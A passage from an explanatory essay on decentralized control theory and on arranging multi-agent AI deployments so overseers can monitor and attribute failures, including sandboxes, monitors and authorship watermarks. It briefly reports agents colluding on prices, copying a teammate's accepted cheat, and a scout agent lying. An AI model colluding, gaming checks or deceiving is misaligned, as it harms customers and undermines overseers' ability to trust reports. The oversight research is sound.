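Two conditions let You and Zhang avoid such cases. Agents never share actions that have no effect on the system, and any action that does have an effect must show up in at least one other agent's next observation. Under these conditions, working back from the last step gives the best rules. This helps because the convex problem for the whole run can be too large to solve efficiently.

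Partial nestedness helps much less when choices are discrete, such as whether to deploy. In a static team, no action affects what anyone else sees, so every static team is partially nested. But Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that finding the best rules for static teams with discrete choices is NP-hard. Partial nestedness removes the need to signal, but each agent's best rule still depends on the others' rules.

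### The fictitious coordinator

Another approach uses the information that all the agents share. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) begins with two agents that each see one common bit and one private bit and then choose between two actions. Each agent has four possible combinations of bits and therefore 2⁴ = 16 rules for choosing an action, which gives 256 pairs of rules. But the planner can treat the two values of the common bit separately, so that each agent only needs a rule for its private bit. Each agent has four such rules, which gives 16 pairs for each value of the common bit, so the planner compares 32 pairs instead of 256.

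The saving grows with the amount of common information. With ten common bits instead of one, each agent would have 2²⁰⁴⁸ rules, but the planner would still compare 16 pairs for each of the 1,024 common values, or 16,384 in total.

To extend this to teams that act repeatedly, Nayyar and colleagues use a fictitious coordinator, like the one for assistance games, who sees only the common information. The derivation goes as follows:

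1. Split what each agent knows into a common part c, which is in a memory that every agent reads, and a private part ℓᵢ.
2. Let the coordinator look at c and give each agent i a prescription γᵢ, which is a rule that maps private information to an action. Agent i then takes the action γᵢ(ℓᵢ). Any joint policy becomes a list of prescriptions once c is fixed, so the coordinator can reproduce every joint policy and the team loses nothing.
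3. Treat the coordinator as a single agent with partial observations. The hidden state consists of the state of the world, s, and everyone's private information. The coordinator's action is the list of prescriptions, and its observation is whatever the agents add to the shared memory.
4. Condense the common information into a belief π, the probability of each combination of s and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, given c and the earlier prescriptions.
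5. Work back from the last step. The value of a belief is V_t(π) = max E[R(s, a) + V_{t+1}(π′)], where the maximum is over all lists of prescriptions and π′ is the next belief.
6. Remove the coordinator. Every agent knows c and the plan, so each can calculate π and look up its own prescription.

This resolves the endless regress in which each agent needs beliefs about the others' beliefs. An agent still doesn't know what another agent has seen, but it knows which rule the other is applying, and all the agents calculate the same π. The coordinator need not exist, as Mahajan stresses, so it differs from an orchestrator, which is a real agent that hands out work.

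The planner's single-agent problem has an unusually large set of actions, because each action gives every agent a prescription, which is a list of rules for what to do after each possible private observation. If an agent has four possible private observations and three actions, it has 3⁴ = 81 possible prescriptions. Two such agents have 6,561 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. With three agents, eight private observations and four actions, each agent has 4⁸ = 65,536 prescriptions, and there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations to compare for every belief at every step. At a billion combinations per second, a single belief would take more than three days. The method therefore works well only when agents have little private information. Mahajan (2014) notes in *Decentralized stochastic control* that, in the worst case, the computation required grows doubly exponentially with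 the number of agents, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The coordinator approach also requires a shared memory that never loses anything, because the belief at each step builds on everything in it. An agent that condenses its context and drops old shared messages breaks this condition. The protocol for what goes into the memory must also be fixed in advance. Garrido-Merchán classes the coordinator as an exact reduction to a single-agent problem, but the planner needs a full model to update the belief.

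### Sharing after a delay

In a team with delayed sharing, agents share all their information after a fixed number of steps. They act as a single agent if there is no delay and share nothing if the delay is infinite.

Dec-Tiger, the problem with two doors and a tiger, becomes easy if the agents share what they hear with a delay of one step. Each agent then knows all the earlier sounds, and only its latest one is private. The earlier sounds reduce to a single number, the count from the left minus the count from the right. An agent has two possible private sounds and three actions, so there are nine prescriptions for each agent, and the coordinator compares 81 pairs for each belief. Over four steps, it makes fewer than 1,000 comparisons, even including the cases in which someone has opened a door and the tiger has moved at random. Without sharing, the team has about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies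 over the same four steps.

The number of prescriptions rises steeply with the delay, since each extra step doubles the number of private histories:

| Delay in steps | Private histories per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Pairs per belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | about 43 million |
| 4 | 16 | about 43 million | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

Witsenhausen proposed this structure in 1971 and asserted that the planner could replace all the common information with the probability of each state at the time of the latest shared observations. According to Mahajan, others proved this true for a delay of one step and false for longer delays. With a longer delay, agents have already taken actions that the others have not yet seen, and how those actions relate to the agents' observations depends on the rules the agents were following. The planner therefore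 also has to track the probabilities of the private information, as the coordinator's belief does. Nayyar and colleagues found the first correct summary for longer delays about forty years after Witsenhausen's proposal.

The coordinator approach also applies to periodic sharing, in which agents exchange all their information at set intervals. Planning is easiest just after an exchange, when only each agent's latest observation is private, and hardest just before the next one.

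If agents never share information, their private histories keep growing and the method saves little. In *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kao and Subramanian (2021) propose replacing each agent's history with a summary that predicts rewards and later observations almost as well. They derive a limit on the team's loss of reward that depends on the errors in the summaries and the number of steps left. In the one-agent version of the tiger problem, ten sounds, each heard from the left or the right, can form 1,024 histories. The agent can replace its history with the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds, which takes only 11 values, without losing any reward.

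### Deciding what to share

In delayed sharing, agents cannot choose what they report. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) let agents decide whether to share more than a fixed protocol requires, with a penalty for each extra item. "Quasi-classical" is another name for partially nested.

Such problems are hard unless several conditions hold together. If the team is not quasi-classical under the fixed protocol, finding even a nearly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, because high penalties can keep the agents from sharing enough information to make it quasi-classical. If the team is quasi-classical but agents may use their private information to decide what to report, the problem is still NP-hard because, as with costly messages, an agent's silence then conveys information.

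Liu and colleagues therefore require the decision about what to share to depend only on common information, though the content shared can be private. At the shop, the rule "post all test results every hour while the database is converting" would meet this condition if all three agents can rely on each other to know about the conversion. The rule "post test results that look odd" would not, because only the agent that has seen the results can tell whether they look odd.

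The agents' combined observations must also be informative about the state. Shared information then matters less as it ages, so the planner can keep only the recent part. Under these and a few further conditions, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows roughly like the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, this might mean 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an exponential method. Even 10³⁰ steps is far beyond any computer, so the guarantee is mainly useful for describing how the difficulty grows.

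A further condition is that the planner can quickly find the best prescriptions for a single step, which is itself NP-hard in general. Liu and colleagues give several ways to ensure this. For example, it holds when one agent controls the state at each step and the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each agent.

In their experiments, agents learned policies for Dec-Tiger and for a small grid world. The fixed protocol was sharing with a delay of one step. The table shows average scores over ten steps, after subtracting penalties:

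| Penalty for extra sharing | Dec-Tiger | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| No extra sharing | 3.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 per item | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 per item | 3.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 per item | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| Everything shared free | 3.87 | 0.15 |

Making sharing easier generally helped, but sharing everything did very badly over ten steps in the grid world. Full sharing cannot do worse than partial sharing if the agents use the information optimally. The same team scored 0.48 over four steps, and because no reward was negative, the best policy would earn at least that much over ten. The learning method must have failed to find a good policy with so much information.

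### Agents that do not affect one another

Agents can also keep much of their information private if their work is separate. Suppose two agents each maintain one of a company's websites. Each sees the full condition of its own site, and nothing it does changes the other site or what the other agent sees. The sites are connected only through the reward, because the company loses many more customers if both are down at once.

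Theorists call this a decentralised Markov decision process with independent transitions and observations. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* showed that such problems are NP-complete. They are easier than the general case because an agent learns nothing about the other agent from its own past, so its rule can ignore everything except the current condition of its own site and the time. With 100 possible conditions and 24 hours, the rule is a table of 2,400 entries. A rule that covered every history would need about 10⁴⁸ entries for the last hour alone. Because the tables are short, a computer can calculate the expected reward of a pair of them in polynomial time, which places the problem in NP.

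Finding the best pair can still be hard, since the best time for one agent to take its site down depends on when the other does. If the reward were also a sum of separate rewards, the overseer could plan for each agent alone in polynomial time.

Anthropic's search for security flaws came close to this structure, while its agents that built a computer game together were far from it. Even limited interaction between agents can remove the benefit. *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments* (Allen, 2009) examined several popular models in which agents interact only in limited ways, and found that worst-case intractability was more widespread than researchers had known. Limited interaction may still help in typical cases. Allen also developed measures of how agents influence one another that correlated with how well standard solvers performed.

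### Large populations of similar agents

When a team has thousands of similar agents, a planner may be able to ignore individuals and track only what share of them takes each action. Physicists call this kind of simplification a mean-field approximation.

In *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*, Bayraktar and Kara (2026) study agents that each receive their own noisy observations of the same hidden state. The agents' actions affect the state and the cost only through the share of agents taking each action. With infinitely many agents, chance differences average out, so the history of the hidden state determines these shares exactly. The planner then only has to find one rule for all the agents to follow.

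The shared rule may have to be random. Suppose a team should send half its jobs to each of two servers, and the agents have no information that distinguishes them. If they all follow the same deterministic rule, they all pick the same server. If each flips a coin, 10,000 agents will typically split within about half a percentage point of evenly. But two agents flipping coins will pick the same server half the time, and giving them different rules would work better, so a single shared rule is not always optimal for a finite team.

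Bayraktar and Kara prove that the error from using the infinite team's rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N agents, so a hundred times as many agents cuts the error to a tenth. But their bound grows exponentially with the length of the memory the rule uses. If each extra step of memory doubled the bound, the team would need four times as many agents per step to keep it the same, or about a million times as many for ten steps. Even the simplified problem cannot be solved directly, because the planner has to search an infinite-dimensional space of rules.

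The approximation also assumes that the agents' observation errors are independent. If a thousand copies of one model all misread a log in the same way, their errors would not average out. The approximation also does not fit the networks in which Vaid's agents copied their neighbours' cheating, where it mattered whose work each agent saw, or the shop, where C alone decides whether to deploy.

### Ordered information and information forks

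Some overseers want a guarantee for every run rather than good average performance. In distributed synthesis, an algorithm receives a specification and a description of what each agent observes. It must either construct programs for the agents that satisfy the specification whatever happens, or report that none exist. A specification might require that the team never deploy during a conversion and eventually answer every complaint.

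Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can, in general, synthesize agents that satisfy a given specification, even for two agents. In their proof, the specification requires both agents to write out the steps of a computer program's run. Each agent starts when it receives a private input signal, and neither knows when the other started. The specification also requires their outputs to be consistent in a way that forces both to reproduce the real run, and they can satisfy it only if the program eventually stops. A general synthesis algorithm could therefore determine which programs stop, which no algorithm can do.

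Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe found the exact boundary in 2005. As *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes it, the problem is decidable exactly when there is no information fork, meaning no two agents that each receive information from outside that is hidden from the other. For example:

- **Fork:** A sees only the customer logs, and B sees only the database.
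- **No fork:** A sees the logs and the database, and B sees only the database.

Without a fork, the agents can be ranked so that each knows at least as much as those below it. A pipeline has this property if only the first agent receives information from outside and each later agent sees only what the previous one passes on. *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis* (2015) shows that the same boundary applies when specifications can also require a response within some fixed time.

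*Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) explains that for any structure with a fork, at least one specification makes the problem undecidable, but others may still be manageable. An overseer can also use bounded synthesis, which looks only for programs up to a chosen size. It can find small programs for any structure, but a failed search does not rule out larger ones.

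Decidability also depends on what agents share when they synchronise. In Pnueli and Rosner's model, the problem is undecidable for an orchestrator whose helpers each receive their own information, because this structure has a fork. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012) shows that the problem becomes decidable for such teams in a different model, where agents that synchronise exchange everything they know. Solving it still takes exponential time for an orchestrator with helpers that do not talk to each other, and each further layer of helpers adds another exponential to the running time, according to *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014).

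*Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that requiring all the agents to run the same program can make the problem undecidable even without a fork.

A team can have a fork and still be partially nested. The two agents that rented servers in separate data centres had a fork because each saw a private signal, and they were partially nested because neither affected what the other saw. A pair of linear equations gave their best rules because they were partially nested and the team wanted the lowest average cost, not a guarantee about every run. An overseer therefore has to decide what to require of a team before judging whether its information structure is a good one.

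### Easy to plan for, hard to check

A structure that makes planning tractable may not make verification or attribution any easier. Planning for the exclusive-or team is easy because neither agent affects what the other sees and the best rule is obviously to report the truth, but the team's failures cannot be traced to one agent.

With common information, an overseer who reads the shared memory can work out which prescription each agent should have followed, but not what private information the agent applied it to. The overseer therefore can't tell whether a bad action was a mistake or the right response to a misleading observation. Delayed sharing lets the overseer check this once the delay has passed, because the memory then holds every observation and action, but it doesn't help the overseer stop a bad deployment before then.

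Under partial nestedness, later agents' contexts include copies of earlier agents' information. An overseer who saves those contexts has the evidence needed to check a handoff, such as the logs behind A's description, but also has much more to read. In a very large population, many agents often each contribute a little to an outcome, so there may be no single responsible agent to find.

Synthesis comes closest to combining planning and verification into one task, because the programs it constructs are guaranteed to satisfy their specification. That guarantee does not extend to language-model agents, whose rules come from training and instructions.

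| Structure | What must hold | What becomes computable | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially nested | Agents know all that those who affect their observations knew | Best rules for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, which are linear | Discrete choices; long contexts; attribution from results alone |
| Common information | A shared memory that loses nothing; little private information | Best prescriptions, by single-agent planning | Many agents or private observations; checking private inputs |
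| Delayed sharing | Everyone learns everything after a short delay | The same, with few prescriptions if the delay is one or two steps | Long delays; stopping errors before the delay ends |
| Chosen sharing, quasi-classical | Common information decides what agents share; combined observations are informative | Nearly best policies in quasi-polynomial time | Large problems; reports that depend on private information |
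| Independent agents | Agents affect each other only through the reward | Short rules that are quick to evaluate | Finding the best rules (NP-complete); attribution when the reward combines their results |
| Large population | Similar agents, independent errors, no agent that matters alone | One shared rule that is nearly optimal | Long memories; small teams; naming a responsible agent |
| No information fork | Agents can be ranked by what they know | Programs that satisfy a specification in every run, if any exist | Very long running times; identical agents; agents that nobody synthesised |

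## Arranging real deployments so that they can be overseen

An overseer who cannot compute the best rules for a team can still choose who sees what. That choice affects how well the agents work together and what evidence remains after a failure.

### Six common patterns

| Pattern | Who knows what | What the overseer can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with summaries | Helpers see their own work, and the orchestrator sees their reports | What the orchestrator read and decided, but not what the reports left out |
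| Orchestrator with full transcripts | The orchestrator sees everything the helpers saw, but helpers do not see each other's work | Each decision and the evidence behind it, if the transcripts include inputs |
| Chain of handoffs | Each agent sees its own sources and what the previous agent passed on | The order of the steps and the content of each handoff |
| Peers with a shared append-only log (nobody can change or delete entries) | Everyone can read every entry, but new work is private until its author posts it | What each agent could have known at each step, and what it did know if the log also records reads |
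| Peers with private channels | Any two agents may know things that the others do not | Public results, plus private messages if the agents' software saved them |
| Agents with different owners | Each owner sees only its own agents' contexts | One side of each exchange, plus whatever records the other owners provide |

When an orchestrator receives only summaries, none of the structures that make planning tractable is guaranteed. The helpers do not know everything the orchestrator knows, so they cannot work out its instructions for themselves, as they could with a fictitious coordinator. The NEXP bound applies to such teams in the worst case. For a typical team, the theory only suggests that the summaries matter a great deal. TeamGym also suggests this, since its coordinators often asked well-informed agents questions that were too narrow.

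An orchestrator can plan like a single agent if it reads the helpers' full transcripts before every decision and the helpers only carry out its choices. In practice, helpers make many choices between reports, so the team is closer to one with delayed sharing, except that information flows only to the orchestrator. The team is usually not partially nested either, because a helper does not see the other transcripts that led to its assignment.

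A chain of handoffs is partially nested if every agent passes on everything it knows. Agents then don't need to signal through their actions, but the best decision rules can still be hard to find when choices are discrete. If agents pass on only their finished work, Witsenhausen's counterexample suggests that the work may carry information that no message contains, as B's version numbers could.

The common-information method applies to a shared log if every agent reads the whole log before acting and the planner has a full model. Without a model, the method only suggests limiting private information and posting it soon. If each agent must post an entry and receive its place in the log before it acts, the log can also establish the order of events, which separate logs may not show. Entries posted after the agents act show only the order of posting.

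When agents can communicate privately, the overseer cannot treat their answers as independent, because the agents may have agreed on them. Closing the private channels may not prevent collusion. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight competing sellers, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a direct channel still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

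Team theory applies only when agents share an objective, and agents with different owners often do not. Reid and colleagues warn that as agents cross organisational boundaries, each organisation has less control and failures become harder to detect and contain. Conflicts can arise even between users of one service. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four test environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Naming a leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents share a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders.

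An overseer who depends on another company's agents has to secure access to records in advance. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations deploying agents require audit rights, independent review and access to the records of any incident.

### The shop under two patterns

Suppose the engineer adds an orchestrator that reads summaries. A reports that some saved cards fail at checkout. B reports that the checkout now uses the current card format and passes every test. C reports that the servers are healthy and ready. The orchestrator approves the deployment, and the payments fail as before. The next morning, the engineer finds that all three summaries were accurate and the decision to deploy was reasonable. To learn about the date or the database conversion, the engineer would need to read the contexts of A and C.

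Now suppose the three agents share an append-only log instead, with rules about what to post:

1. A posts the failing log entries themselves, with names and card numbers masked but dates intact.
2. B posts its change and lists the data formats that the new code accepts.
3. C posts the state of the database, reads every earlier entry and checks B's list against that state before it deploys.

C would then see that the code accepts only the new format and that two thirds of the records are still in the old one. If C deployed anyway, the log would show that it had read both facts. If B listed the formats wrongly, the engineer could find the error by comparing the list with the code. The log would help much less if the engineer had not thought to ask about formats, because B might not realise that they mattered.

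### Evidence on orchestrators and independent agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralised agents debated each other. Centralised agents reported to an orchestrator that checked their work. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between the other agents. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task set and single agent or team structure, with the same tools and instructions and matched computing budgets. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, programming and planning in the game Minecraft.

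| Organisation | Success rate | Extra turns compared with one agent | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The error factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factor of 17 for independent teams therefore does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers, and it is hard to interpret because their agents never communicate. When Kim and colleagues divided each team's rate of failed tasks by the single agent's, they got factors of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply about 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for centralised ones. The trace-level factor also did not significantly predict performance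 once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

The rate of context omissions, in which an agent fails to use a needed fact that came up earlier, is more useful for an overseer. It was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. An orchestrator that checks reports therefore seems to catch some lost facts, although it cannot recover a fact that no report contains. Hybrid teams, which add direct contact between helpers, showed no clear benefit. They needed far more turns than centralised teams, and misunderstandings and conflicts between agents rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

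The task affected performance more than the team's organisation did. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while another read the news. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Most of the teams were small, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

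### How Anthropic supervised 1,000 agents

Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem combined an orchestrator, the lead agent, with a shared database and code repository. According to Martin, the company supervised the run in several layers:

- Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated machine with no internet access. A single gateway carried its requests to the model, the database and the repository.
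- A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.
- An offline monitor reviewed all of the team's actions.
- A grader checked the proofs that agents submitted to the main branch of the repository.

None of these layers requires anyone to reconstruct why an agent acted as it did. The sandbox limits the harm an agent can do, and the grader can test a proof regardless of who wrote it. The shop has no equivalent of the grader, since its tests missed the older card format. C's deployment command was routine, so a classifier would have stopped it only if it had information about both the code and the database.

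The first version of the project shows how shared state can prevent failures. After agents lost track of the project in early attempts, the team moved to a platform called Prove2Me. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so any agent can look up which pieces are ready to work on. Each proof has its own file, so many agents can work without editing the same text. According to Anthropic's technical report on that run, the agents also checked one another's statements, and the only mathematics a human wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

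Teams of peers can also work this way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). The agents claimed tasks through locks recorded in the repository's history, so an overseer can see which agent was working on which task. Carlini stresses that the automatic check on the agents' work must be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem.

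### Marking text with its author

Sometimes the overseer has no log, for example because someone pasted a team's report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical mark of each agent's identity in the text that agent writes.

1. Each agent has a secret key. Before the agent picks a token, software slightly raises the scores of some candidates and lowers those of others, in a pattern set by the key and the preceding tokens. Because the pattern keeps changing, the agent does not visibly favour particular words.
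2. An auditor with a registry of all the keys measures how well each token fits each agent's pattern, and averages the results over a sliding window of text.
3. The auditor looks for places where the best-fitting agent changes, divides the text there and assigns each segment to an agent.

Averaging is necessary because each nudge is tiny. Suppose the fit averages 0 in other agents' text and 0.3 in the agent's own, with a standard deviation of 1 per token. Chance shifts the average by about 0.1 over 100 tokens, so the mark stands out, but by about 0.32 over 10 tokens, which can hide the mark completely.

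In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 74% to 84% for older marking methods and at most 32% for language models guessing from the text alone. The marks did not significantly change accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from the failed runs in Who&When. With the marks, three attribution methods named the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of runs, compared with at most 4.2% without them. The low scores without marks are unsurprising, because a method can hardly name the right agent when the text contains no names. Accuracy in finding the decisive step remained low, between 4% and 15%.

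The method requires every agent to cooperate and the auditor to hold the keys. It also requires control over how the model picks tokens, which a company that rents a model from an outside provider may not have. Heavy rewriting erodes the marks, and if an orchestrator rewrites its helpers' reports, the final text will mostly carry the orchestrator's mark. Nian and colleagues do not address forgery. Even perfect marks would show only who wrote a passage, so at the shop they would confirm that A wrote the description but not that A had seen the date.

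### Coordination transparency

Builders of multi-agent systems do not yet agree on what an overseer should be able to see. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, a study of early adopters, call transparency in such systems "under-defined". Jeremiah Bohr, writing in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026, argues that many control panels create an illusion of governance, because they suggest control while the agents coordinate out of reach. He proposes "coordination transparency", which focuses on the interactions between agents instead of explaining individual outputs afterwards. It has four components, which the shop could use as follows:

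| Component | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|
| Interaction logging | Save every description, edit and test result that passes between agents |
| Live coordination monitoring | Alert the engineer when B's code and C's database use different formats |
| Intervention hooks | Let the engineer or a program pause a deployment |
| Boundary conditions | Forbid deployment during a database conversion |

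The ban on deployment would have prevented the accident, but an interaction log would not have, since no message mentioned the date or the conversion. The monitor would need access to the agents' observations as well as their messages. Live monitoring helps only if a fault becomes visible in time for someone to use the hook.

### What sharing costs

Sharing more information takes up context because agents have to read what the others post. A database like Anthropic's reduces this reading by letting agents look up only the entries they need, but those entries are then no longer common information. Larger teams also use more tokens in total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, on application-building tasks, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

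Sharing logs can also compromise privacy. The shop can mask card numbers before A posts its log entries, but an overcautious filter might remove the dates too. Full transcripts shared between companies can reveal customers' data, business plans or weaknesses in a system. Hidden marks in a text could help, since they let an auditor check who wrote it without seeing any company's logs.

A shared record can also spread errors and attacks, because a false entry or malicious instruction in it can reach every agent that reads it. Agents may also copy what they read, as Vaid's agents did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Suppose three reviewers each miss a flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in one case in 1,000. That rises to one in ten if the second and third adopt the first reviewer's verdict.

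### Keeping some agents separate

In Anthropic's search for security flaws, agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The two approaches were about equally efficient in the parts of the code that both searched. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the separate agents found nine that the forum agents missed despite using far more tokens. This may be partly because the separate agents had to search their assigned parts, while the forum agents could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find.

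Separate sources also help expose false reports. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' observations partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when that scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. If the scouts had copied from one another before reporting, the contradictions might have disappeared. The two-prover theorem, MIP = NEXP, also depends on provers who cannot confer.

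Separating copies of one model does not make their judgments fully independent. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. An overseer who wants independent reviews should consider using different models or giving reviewers different evidence.

An overseer can have agents share facts but judge them separately. Each reviewer reads the original evidence and posts a verdict before seeing anyone else's. At the shop, the engineer could add a reviewer, D, built on a different model. D would read the masked customer logs, the code and the state of the database, but not A's description or B's explanation. It would then have all the facts needed to stop the deployment. D would also combine kinds of access that the shop normally keeps separate, so the engineer should make that access read-only.
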